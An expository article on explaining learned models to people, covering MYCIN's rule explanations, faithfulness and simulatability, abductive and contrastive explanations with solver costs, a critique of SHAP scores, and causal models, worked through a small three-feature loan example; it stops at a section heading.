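# Explaining learned models to people: logical rules, causal models, knowledge graphs and natural language

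## What an explanation of a learned model is and how it is judged

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from instructions a person wrote. For example, a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan gives a training procedure thousands of past loans with their outcomes. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to match its predictions to the outcomes as closely as it can. Similar methods produce programs that read medical scans, sort job applications and write text. An explanation of such a model is an account, meant for a person, of why it produced a given output.

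Researchers who build and test these accounts call their field explainable AI or interpretability, but they have never agreed on a definition of its subject. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that the word "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed the definition "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which leaves open what counts as understandable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

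### Programs that could print their reasons

Before learned models became common, many AI programs were expert systems, which drew conclusions by applying if-then rules that specialists supplied. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infectious diseases. Its Rule 009 was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8, where 1 means definite) that it is *Neisseria*.

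Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question, written in the programming language LISP. The group then noticed that showing the rule in English would give a physician at least part of the reason for the question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a library of 60 building blocks that MYCIN's rule writers used to compose every rule. Each block had an English template with blanks, so the program could print any rule in English, including new ones. MYCIN also kept a "history tree", a record of each goal it pursued, each rule it tried and why a rule failed.

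In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, the program printed Rule 037, listing the three conditions it had already established and the one that the answer would settle. After a second WHY, it showed the goal one level higher, which was to identify the organism. The command HOW moved down the tree of reasoning, towards the evidence. At the bottom of one branch, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

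The printed rules still left a good deal out. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that they could not learn much from them. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight, but the program did not include the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also had no justification for the order of its questions. It tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is a good one. MYCIN's users wanted both, but for many rules it could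 supply only an explanation.

Explanations also became hard to get with learned models. The computation can still be traced as accurately as MYCIN's, but the trace consists of multiplications and additions. No physician wrote these steps, and physicians have no words for what most of them represent. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, describe how research moved from presenting traces to making the model itself intelligible. They add that a learned model often returns only a score or a probability, which gives its user little context.

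### A loan model with three inputs

A small model shows why the parameters do not help much. It takes three yes/no features of a loan applicant: steady income (I), clean credit record (R) and guarantor (G), a person who promises to repay if the borrower does not. These features give eight possible kinds of applicant. The model approves an applicant if (I and R) or G. Ana has a steady income but neither a clean record nor a guarantor, so the model refuses her. Ben has all three, so it approves him.

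| I | R | G | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | Ana |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | Ben |

Suppose training produced this behaviour and nobody wrote the formula down. The fitted model might compute I + R + 2G and approve at a total of 2 or more, or it might compute 0.9I + 1.4R + 2.3G with the same threshold. All eight decisions would be the same. Someone who read the second set of weights would conclude that the record counts about one and a half times as much as income, even though swapping the values of I and R never changes a decision. Lipton gives the more realistic example of a flu-risk model, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old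 age or immunodeficiency. These models have only one layer of weights. Printing the full table of decisions doesn't solve the problem either, because with thirty yes/no features it would have more than a billion rows.

An explanation format is the form in which a person receives some part of this information. A rule gives conditions and an outcome. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from its causes. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and an explanation can follow a path through them. A text explanation is written in ordinary prose. A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly changed input for which the model makes a different decision. Formats can be combined, as in a picture with a caption.

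| Format | Explanation for Ana |
|---|---|
| Rule | If an applicant has no clean record and no guarantor, the model refuses. |
| Causal model | "Qualifies alone" depends on income and record, approval depends on "qualifies alone" or a guarantor, and setting the record to clean would switch both on. |
| Knowledge-graph path | Ana has an unpaid bill, which rules out a clean record, which approval without a guarantor requires. |
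| Text | The model refused you because your record is not clean and you have no guarantor. |
| Counterfactual example | An applicant with a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor gets the loan. |
| Image and text | A drawing shows one ticked box (income) and two empty ones, over the caption "One more tick would bring approval". |

All six explanations are correct, and they give Ana different information. The rule holds whatever her income is, but would no longer hold if either condition were removed. Logicians call such a minimal guarantee an abductive explanation. The counterfactual example gives her a goal. The unpaid bill in the graph path comes from outside the model, which received only the value R = 0. The path doesn't show which of its links played any part in the computation.

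Each entry is also a local explanation, which means it explains one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, and the formula "(I and R) or G" would serve as one here. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations suit scientific understanding and the search for bias, while someone whose loan application was rejected needs the reasons for that decision.

One way to explain a finished model is to run a separate procedure on it, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to restrict the model from the start to a form people can read, such as a short list of rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models, saying their explanations are more faithful by design. That is a reasonable default for a model the size of the loan example, but readability depends on a model's size as much as its type. Lipton points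 out that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts its decision trees as readable only after limiting their depth.

### What people ask for

Miller drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect when they ask each other why something happened. His main finding is that someone who asks why P happened nearly always means "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, often unspoken, is the foil. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than switching on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

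Explanations are easier to give when the question contrasts two outcomes. In Miller's example, a user asks why a program that classifies pictures of arthropods labelled one a spider rather than a beetle. It is sufficient to answer that the animal has eight legs instead of six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two of its many causes. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, and a good explanation takes account of what the listener already believes.

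The right explanation for Ana depends on the foil. If she asks why the model refused her rather than approving her, there are two good answers, a clean record or a guarantor, and a considerate explainer might pick the one she can do something about. If she asks why it refused her and not Ben, the explanation should mention both the record and the guarantor, because she and Ben differ on both.

This may not fully carry over to learned models, because most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining everyday events to one another. He does cite user studies by Lim and Dey in which people often asked context-aware software "why not" questions. He also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, holding that a curious person may ask about a plain fact with no foil in mind and then wants an uninterrupted causal account.

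Selecting causes also carries a risk, because the explainer decides which ones the listener hears about and may choose those that serve the explainer's own interests. Miller remarks that when the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better than the true cause.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, from plausibility, how convincing it is to a reader. They see a danger in explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, "The model refused Ana because her income looked unreliable" is plausible but false. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with the computation. A system trained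 to imitate human-written explanations is prone to this problem, since its training rewards resemblance to what people write.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot test faithfulness by rating explanations, because a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary.

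Researchers test faithfulness against the model itself, and each test depends on an assumption. One common measure is fidelity, which is how often an explanation that can be used to make decisions gives the same decision as the model. The rule "approve only applicants with a guarantor" agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight rows, including Ana's and Ben's. It gives the wrong decision for applicants with a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor, who may well be most of the bank's customers. Even perfect agreement would not show that an explanation is faithful, because a program that looked up the eight rows in a stored table would always match the weighted sum but work quite differently.

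In another test, erasure, the tester removes the features that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. This assumes that features contribute independently, which isn't true for Ben. The model still approves him if the tester sets any one of his three features to 0, so erasing them one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation that simplifies must lose information. They ask researchers to report how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and regions of input, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful. They also want researchers to apply the same tests to models described as inherently interpretable. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word of a text contributes in some neural networks, as a built-in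 explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on this.

### Simulatability and the three levels of evaluation

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. In an older sense, which Lipton used and which is still current, a model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. The newer sense applies to an explanation and is measured as a score. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tasks for measuring it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Researchers have since used versions of these tasks to evaluate language models' explanations of their own answers.

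The test can reveal faults that a check for truth misses. Ana's text explanation correctly gives two reasons why the model refused her. A reader could easily think she must fix both, and would then predict that the model refuses an applicant with a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor, when in fact it approves that applicant. The counterfactual example states this outcome directly, but it doesn't help the reader predict the decision for an applicant with a guarantor and no income.

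Doshi-Velez and Kim place simulation in the middle of a scheme with three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | What it could look like for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | nobody; a formula stands in for quality | count the conditions in each rule |
| Human-grounded | lay people on a simplified task | ask volunteers to predict decisions on new applicants |
| Application-grounded | experts on the real task | see whether loan officers catch more wrong refusals |

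Evaluations cost more further down the table. The automatic level is cheap, but it depends on earlier evidence that the formula measures something people need. For example, rules with fewer conditions may be easier to use, but experiments with people have to show this first. At the level of real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations to be compared with those from human experts and judged by whether they help people find errors or reduce discrimination. Later experiments also measure whether people follow the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

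They regard success on the real task as strong evidence. This is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about user performance, because the evidence concerns usefulness and the warning concerns faithfulness. An experiment with loan officers measures usefulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as the punctuation example shows. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as three separate qualities, each needing its own tests.

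Researchers rarely test explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of all the papers collected, had run a human study. A keyword search will miss studies that use other words, and some of the papers may never have claimed to make anything easier for people to understand. Even if the true share were ten times higher, more than 90% of the papers would offer no evidence from people.

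## Logical rules: fitted rules and provably sufficient reasons

MYCIN could print its rules because people had written them. A learned model usually contains no rules, so an explanatory rule has to be derived from its behaviour or its formula. One approach collects many of the model's decisions and fits a rule to them. The other uses the model's formula to prove that certain feature values guarantee the decision. Fitting rules takes little computation and works for any model that can be queried, but the rules can be wrong about untested inputs. Proofs hold for every input they cover, but for large neural networks they can take hours and produce an explanation that lists several hundred pixels.

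### Rules fitted to a model's decisions

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about single features, and each route through it is an if-then rule. A programmer can explain an unreadable model by training a tree, called a surrogate, to reproduce the model's decisions, rather than the real outcomes, on a set of inputs. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik built in the 1990s, did this for neural networks and generated extra inputs when a branch had too few examples for choosing a good next question.

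Suppose the training set for the loan model contains each of the eight kinds of applicant once. The best first question is whether the applicant has a guarantor. A tree that stops there is the guarantor-only rule, which agrees with the model on seven of the eight rows. Adding a second question, about the record, doesn't improve accuracy, because one of the two applicants with a clean record and no guarantor gets the loan and the other doesn't. The tree matches all eight rows only after a third question, about income. A training procedure that stops as soon as a question doesn't improve accuracy would never add that third question.

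Even a perfect tree can produce a poor rule for one person. Record and income are equally good second questions, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the record comes second, Ana's route is "no guarantor, no clean record, refused". If income comes second, her route is "no guarantor, steady income, no clean record, refused", and she might conclude that her steady income counted against her.

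Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, searches for a rule that explains one decision, without using a tree. It considers rules whose conditions the input satisfies and measures each rule's precision and coverage. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the model makes the same decision, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The search starts with no conditions, adds one at a time, keeps the most promising candidates, and stops once a rule's precision exceeds a threshold such as 95% with high confidence. If several rules pass, it chooses the one with the widest coverage.

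For Ana's refusal, with the eight kinds of applicant equally likely, the candidates compare as follows:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1 |
| steady income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| record not clean | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor, steady income | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no guarantor, record not clean | 1 | 1/4 |

The search would pick "no guarantor" first and then add "record not clean", which raises precision from 3/4 to 1 and halves coverage.

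With more features, there are too many rows to list, so Anchors estimates precision from random inputs that satisfy the rule. Suppose only one in a hundred applicants without a guarantor has both a steady income and a clean record, and so still gets the loan. The rule "no guarantor, so refused" then has a precision of 99% and passes the threshold. A hundred random draws would contain no exceptions about 37% of the time. At another bank, where such applicants make up half of those without a guarantor, the same rule about the same model has a precision of 50%. Precision therefore depends on how the inputs are drawn as well as on the model.

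Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a stricter use of samples. They take a fixed set of inputs, such as the training data, and accept a rule only if no input in the set contradicts it. A computer can check this quickly even for a complex model, but the guarantee covers only the sample. If the sample includes nobody with a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor, the rule "no guarantor, so refused" passes the check.

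### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A proof has to cover every possible input. Write v for the input, κ for the model and c for its decision κ(v). A set X of features is sufficient for the decision if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = c

A set of features X is sufficient for the decision c on input v if every input that agrees with v on the features in X also gets c. The set of all features is always sufficient but uninformative. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

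A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the decision if they are allowed to vary. Formally, it is a minimal set Y for which

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

The definition of an abductive explanation is a claim about all inputs, while that of a contrastive explanation requires only one input. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) note in *Why this and not that?* that abductive explanations are also called "sufficient reasons" and "PI-explanations", and contrastive ones "necessary reasons".

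The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to delete features from the full set. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in v and frees one. It then asks a solver, a program that searches for an input meeting given conditions or proves that none exists, whether the decision can now change. If it can't, the feature stays free. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again and moves on. Here is the run for Ana, who has I = 1, R = 0 and G = 0:

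| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Can the decision change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | R = 0, G = 0 | no | I stays free |
| R | G = 0 | yes, at I = 1, R = 1 | R is fixed again |
| G | R = 0 | yes, at G = 1 | G is fixed again |

The result, {R, G}, is the only abductive explanation of Ana's decision. Her contrastive explanations are {R}, because a clean record alone would get her the loan, and {G}, because a guarantor alone would. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function and input as its running example.

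One pass over the features is enough, because freeing more features can only give the decision more ways to change. A feature that had to be fixed early in the pass will still have to be fixed at the end.

For Ben, who has all three advantages, the answer depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the features. If it tries I, then R, then G, it ends with {G}. In the reverse order it ends with {I, R}. Both sets are minimal, since neither can lose a feature and still be sufficient, but {G} is smaller. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call the smallest possible set a minimum explanation and a set like {I, R} merely minimal. Most algorithms look for a minimal explanation because finding one takes much less computation.

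Ben's case also shows why the solver can't check features separately and then free them together. Freeing any one of his three features still guarantees approval if the other two stay fixed, but freeing all three does not. Boumazouza and colleagues prove that, in general, two features can be individually irrelevant but jointly critical. Erasing features one at a time is a misleading test of faithfulness for the same reason.

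### How each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

| | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | {R, G} | {R}, {G} |
| Ben | {I, R}, {G} | {I, G}, {R, G} |

A set must contain both R and G to hit both of Ana's contrastive sets, but either one alone hits her only abductive set. For Ben, a set that hits {I, R} and {G} must contain G and either I or R, which gives {I, G} and {R, G}. In the other direction, G alone hits both of these sets, and so do I and R together.

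To prove this, first suppose that a sufficient set X shared no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Changing the features in Y could then change the decision while everything in X stayed fixed, so X would not be sufficient. Conversely, suppose X shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Any input with a different decision differs from v on every feature of some contrastive explanation, so it differs from v on at least one feature in X. Every input that agrees with v on X therefore gets the same decision as v, which means X is sufficient.

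The result goes back to Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s and makes it possible to list explanations systematically. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes an algorithm that repeatedly divides the features into a fixed set and a free set. If changing the free features can change the decision, the algorithm shrinks the free set to a contrastive explanation. If not, the fixed features are sufficient for the decision, and the algorithm shrinks the fixed set to an abductive explanation. It then excludes every division that would produce the same explanation again, and stops when no divisions remain.

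The definitions don't require a learned model. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) applies them to logs of events. In one example, a delivery robot must charge immediately after every low-battery warning, but its two-step log ends with a warning. That warning alone is an abductive explanation of the violation, because the log has no later step in which the robot could charge. The paper also proves that contrastive explanations of such logs coincide with actual causes under one recent definition.

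### What a proof costs

How practical this method is depends on how hard it is for the solver to check that the fixed features guarantee the model's decision. For a weighted sum the check is easy, because one total, computed with the free features set to the values that most favour the opposite decision, covers every applicant. One version of the loan model computes 0.9I + 1.4R + 2.3G and approves at 2 or more. If R = 0 and G = 0, the highest possible total is 0.9, so refusal is guaranteed. If only G = 0 is fixed, the total can reach 2.3, so refusal is not guaranteed.

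Decision trees are easy too. The solver checks whether any route to a different decision is compatible with the fixed values, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Fast algorithms also exist for naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate evidence from each feature, and for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the outcome.

Finding even one abductive explanation is computationally hard for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and for neural networks. In a random forest, a feature value that favours approval in one tree may favour refusal in another, so the solver can't find the worst case by considering each feature separately. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. A typical solver computes bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to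 show whether the prediction can change, the solver picks a unit and treats its two cases separately, and in the worst case each additional unit doubles the work.

Solvers can still handle small models. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions made by boosted trees (which add up the scores of many small trees) and neural networks with 24 hidden units, across 21 public datasets. The solvers ran on a laptop and finished every time, usually in under a second.

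Image networks are much harder to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva searched for contrastive explanations of five networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. A standard binary search timed out after four hours on every image for three of the networks, while their parallel version always found an explanation.

Boumazouza and colleagues speed up the search by using a cruder check. Their method computes, in one pass through the network, an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the result towards another class. It then frees as many pixels at once as it can while the sum of their limits stays too small to change the decision. On the larger of their two traffic-sign networks, it produced explanations averaging 322 features in 7 seconds, while the leading earlier method, VeriX+, took 185 seconds and averaged 338. Running the exact solver afterwards raised the total to 138 seconds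 and did not shorten the explanations. On the other traffic-sign network, however, the explanations were longer than those of VeriX+, at 333 features against 313.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest network in this group of papers, taken from earlier research. The network has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. A language model with a few billion parameters is more than a hundred times larger.

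| Source | Model | Average size | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | boosted trees, tabular data | 9 features | 1.5 seconds |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | network with 24 hidden units, tabular data | 20 features | 0.24 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | convolutional network, traffic signs | 322 features | 7 seconds |
| Izza and Marques-Silva | convolutional network, digits (contrastive) | 572 features | 16 minutes |
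| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000-unit network, digits | 452 features | 4 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000-unit network, photographs | 731 features | 7 hours |

The rows are not directly comparable, because they differ in hardware, images and the amount by which pixels could vary, and the last two rows are averages over only three images. They do give the order of magnitude.

In practice solvers have a time limit, so the explanations may not be minimal. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that classifies tumours from nine measurements. The deletion algorithm frees measurements 1 to 5 and finds that measurement 6 can change the result. The solver runs out of time on measurement 7, so the algorithm keeps it fixed to be safe. It then frees 8, and the solver times out again on 9. The explanation {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, but 7 and 9 may be unnecessary. On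 the 230,000-unit network, the solver timed out on every feature in the explanations, so it had not shown that any of them could change the decision.

Their remedy is to put doubtful features in a separate class, "unknown", and let them vary during later checks. This gives the solver more room to find an input with a different decision. In the tumour example, the solver now finds such an input for measurements 8 and 9, leaving only measurement 7 unknown. On the digit images, the new explanations were about as long as before, but 207 of their 457 pixels came with a proven change of decision, and the average time fell from four hours to about 75 minutes.

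Exact explanations computed for a simple surrogate are guaranteed only for the surrogate and may not hold for the original model, as Boumazouza and colleagues note. For the one-question tree above, {G} is a provably sufficient reason for refusing Ana. It is not sufficient for the loan model, which approves applicants who have no guarantor but do have a steady income and a clean record.

### Impossible inputs, long lists and competing answers

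"For every input" includes inputs that can never occur. Suppose the bank lets only applicants with a clean record name a guarantor. Then no applicant has R = 0 and G = 1, but the definitions still count that combination. If the solver skips it, Ana's abductive explanation shrinks from {R, G} to {R}, because her record now rules out both routes to approval. The contrastive explanation {G} disappears, so she isn't led to look for a guarantor the bank wouldn't accept. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several papers that build such constraints into the definitions, including one that extracts them from data. An extracted constraint may be false for the next applicant, and then the guarantee fails for that person.

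Nobody can write down all the constraints that make a grid of pixels a plausible photograph, so for images researchers restrict the claim to inputs within some distance ε of the original. Izza and Marques-Silva give an example with three numerical features, in which the model outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the only abductive explanation is all three features, because a huge x₂ or x₃ would change the output. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, since x₂ + x₃ can't then exceed 3. The hitting-set relation and the link to adversarial examples still hold under this restriction. Adversarial examples are small changes to an input that alter a model's decision, and explainers can use the solvers already built to find them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same kind of limited region.

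I think of the restriction as a trade, and not always a good one.

Small changes to the pixels left out of such an explanation cannot alter the model's prediction, but larger changes might. Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel in an image of a digit vary by 0.05, so their guarantee does not cover a pixel that goes from black to white.

Length is a more serious problem. The digit images have 784 pixels, so an explanation with 452 of them covers more than half the picture. De Palma and colleagues call one such explanation too large to be meaningful, although the pixels proven to change the decision did outline a recognisable alteration of the digit. Explanations for tabular data can also be long. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks on datasets with an average of 27 input features, and the abductive explanations included 20 of them on average.

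One response is to look for the smallest explanation instead of any minimal one. This is more feasible for models designed to allow it, such as neural additive models, which give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares smallest and minimal explanations for such a model.

Another reply is to give up certainty and accept a probabilistic explanation, which is a set of features that, once fixed, gives the decision a probability at or above some threshold. This probability is the precision that Anchors estimates, and here it defines what counts as an explanation. With a threshold of 3/4, {G} is enough to explain Ana's refusal.

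Deletion no longer works reliably for probabilistic explanations. Fixing G alone gives a probability of 3/4, fixing G and I lowers it to 1/2, and fixing all three raises it to 1. If the algorithm tries to free R first, the probability drops to 1/2, so it keeps R and ends with {R, G}, even though {G} would have passed. Probabilistic explanations also depend on which inputs are likely, unlike the exact definition.

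Ben's case has two abductive explanations, and a decision with many features can have far too many to read. If an algorithm returns only one, the order in which it tries the features determines which one. Someone who wants to hide the role of a sensitive feature could pick an order that leaves it out of the explanation.

Izza and Marques-Silva respond by listing up to 100 explanations per image and scoring each pixel by the share of them that contain it. A single convenient explanation is then less likely to mislead, but the scores depend on which kind of explanation is counted. Each of the three features appears in one of Ben's two abductive explanations, whereas the guarantor appears in both of his contrastive explanations and the other two features in one each.

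### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, but it only establishes that one particular change works. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it by adding the new values and the other features that must stay the same. Ana has two such explanations. If she clears her record and keeps her steady income, the model approves her whether or not she has a guarantor. If she finds a guarantor, it approves her regardless of her income and record.

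Their method first finds a contrastive explanation and an input that shows the changed decision. It then computes an abductive explanation for that new input. They prove that there is always one that includes all the changed features, and its remaining features are the ones that must stay the same. For the boosted trees, the method took 2.1 seconds on average. Listing every nearest input with a different decision instead reached a five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases.

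How much the guarantee adds depends on the model. For the boosted trees, an average of 58% of the features could take any value without changing the new decision. For the neural networks the figure was 17%, and in 22% of cases no feature could vary, so the explanation covered a single input and was no stronger than an ordinary counterfactual example. Choosing the new values more carefully reduced the 22% to 12%.

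Miller found that people also ask for comparisons between two cases. Geibinger and colleagues define an answer to "why did this one get P and that one Q?" as three formulas: one that holds for the first case, one that holds for the second, and a shared background. Together with the background, each of the first two must guarantee its own case's outcome, and the total length must be as short as possible. For Ana and Ben, this gives "she has neither a clean record nor a guarantor, and he has a guarantor", with no background needed. The general problem is harder than an ordinary search because the solver must both find suitable formulas and verify them against every possible case. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above the NP-complete problems.

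### Testing feature scores against logic

Many users of explanation tools see only a score for each feature, never a rule. The scores most often come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together, and treats the features as the players. The starting point is the model's average output. As each feature of the input is revealed, the expected output changes, and that change is the feature's contribution. A feature's score is its average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the features.

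Létoffé and colleagues argue that these scores can mislead even when a computer calculates them exactly. One of their examples has two yes/no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the output 1 whatever the value of x₂, so the only abductive explanation is {x₁}. The average output is 3/4. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output by 1/4 to 1, and revealing x₂ then leaves it unchanged. Revealing x₂ first raises the expected output by 1/2 to 5/4, and revealing x₁ then lowers it by 1/4. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ scores 0 although it determines the output, and the irrelevant x₂ scores 1/4.

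They give similar examples for classifiers and for models whose output changes smoothly, so the effect doesn't depend on sudden jumps. They conclude that the most significant published findings based on SHAP should be reassessed.

That conclusion depends on the standard used by Létoffé and colleagues, by which a score is misleading if it is zero for a feature that appears in some abductive explanation, or nonzero for a feature that appears in none. Ana's case suggests that this is too strict for some purposes. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, her SHAP scores are +1/12 for income, −7/24 for the record and −5/12 for the guarantor. Income appears in no abductive explanation of her refusal, so by their standard its score should be zero. But a steady income does help applicants under this model, and a small positive score is a fair way to report that it helped her but wasn't enough. The scores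 in the two-feature example are harder to defend, because a reader who takes zero to mean "unimportant" will be wrong about the only feature that matters.

Their proposed correction keeps the Shapley calculation but changes the payoff to 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't. Ana's record and guarantor now score 1/2 each, and her income scores 0. Ben's guarantor scores 2/3, and his income and record score 1/6 each. The corrected scores have no sign, so they don't show which way a feature pushed the decision.

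The tool nuSHAP estimates these scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 and 0.70 on the two datasets with decision trees, between 0.05 and 0.17 on the three with boosted trees, and 0 for a network that recognises digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digit network and the boosted trees better than the decision trees. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample, so its scores have the same limited guarantee as any other rule tested that way. The comparison had no human participants, and it does not show which ranking would help a loan officer notice a wrong refusal.

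## Causal models of why a decision came out as it did

The logical definitions treat an applicant's features as if each could change independently, but features often change together. Someone who loses a steady job, for example, may soon have unpaid bills too. A causal graph represents such dependence with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes its value from its causes, while factors outside the model supply the starting values. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

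### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a steady job. Of those who do, 80% have a clean record and 90% repay their loans. Of those who don't, 20% have a clean record and 50% repay. The record has no effect on repayment, so the causal graph has only two arrows, from job to record and from job to repayment.

| Group | With a steady job | Repay |
|---|---|---|
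| Applicants who turn out to have a clean record | 80% | 82% |
| Applicants who turn out not to | 20% | 58% |
| All applicants, after a clerk wipes every record clean | 50% | 70% |
| All applicants, after a clerk puts a bad mark on every record | 50% | 70% |

Observing a clean record raises the estimated probability of repayment because it is evidence that the person has a job. Setting the record to clean removes the arrow from job to record in the causal graph, so it doesn't change whether anyone has a job or repays.

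Now the bank trains a model on these applicants without including their jobs in the data. The model will probably favour applicants with a clean record, since a clean record predicts repayment. The causal model of the world still has no arrow from record to repayment, but the causal model of the program has an arrow from record to decision. If the clerk wiped an applicant's record, the applicant might get the loan but would be no more likely to repay it. People easily confuse the two causal models, because "your record made the difference" could describe either. Someone advising applicants needs both, because a new job could change a person's income and record together. Research on causal recourse studies such linked changes.

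### Which features caused the decision

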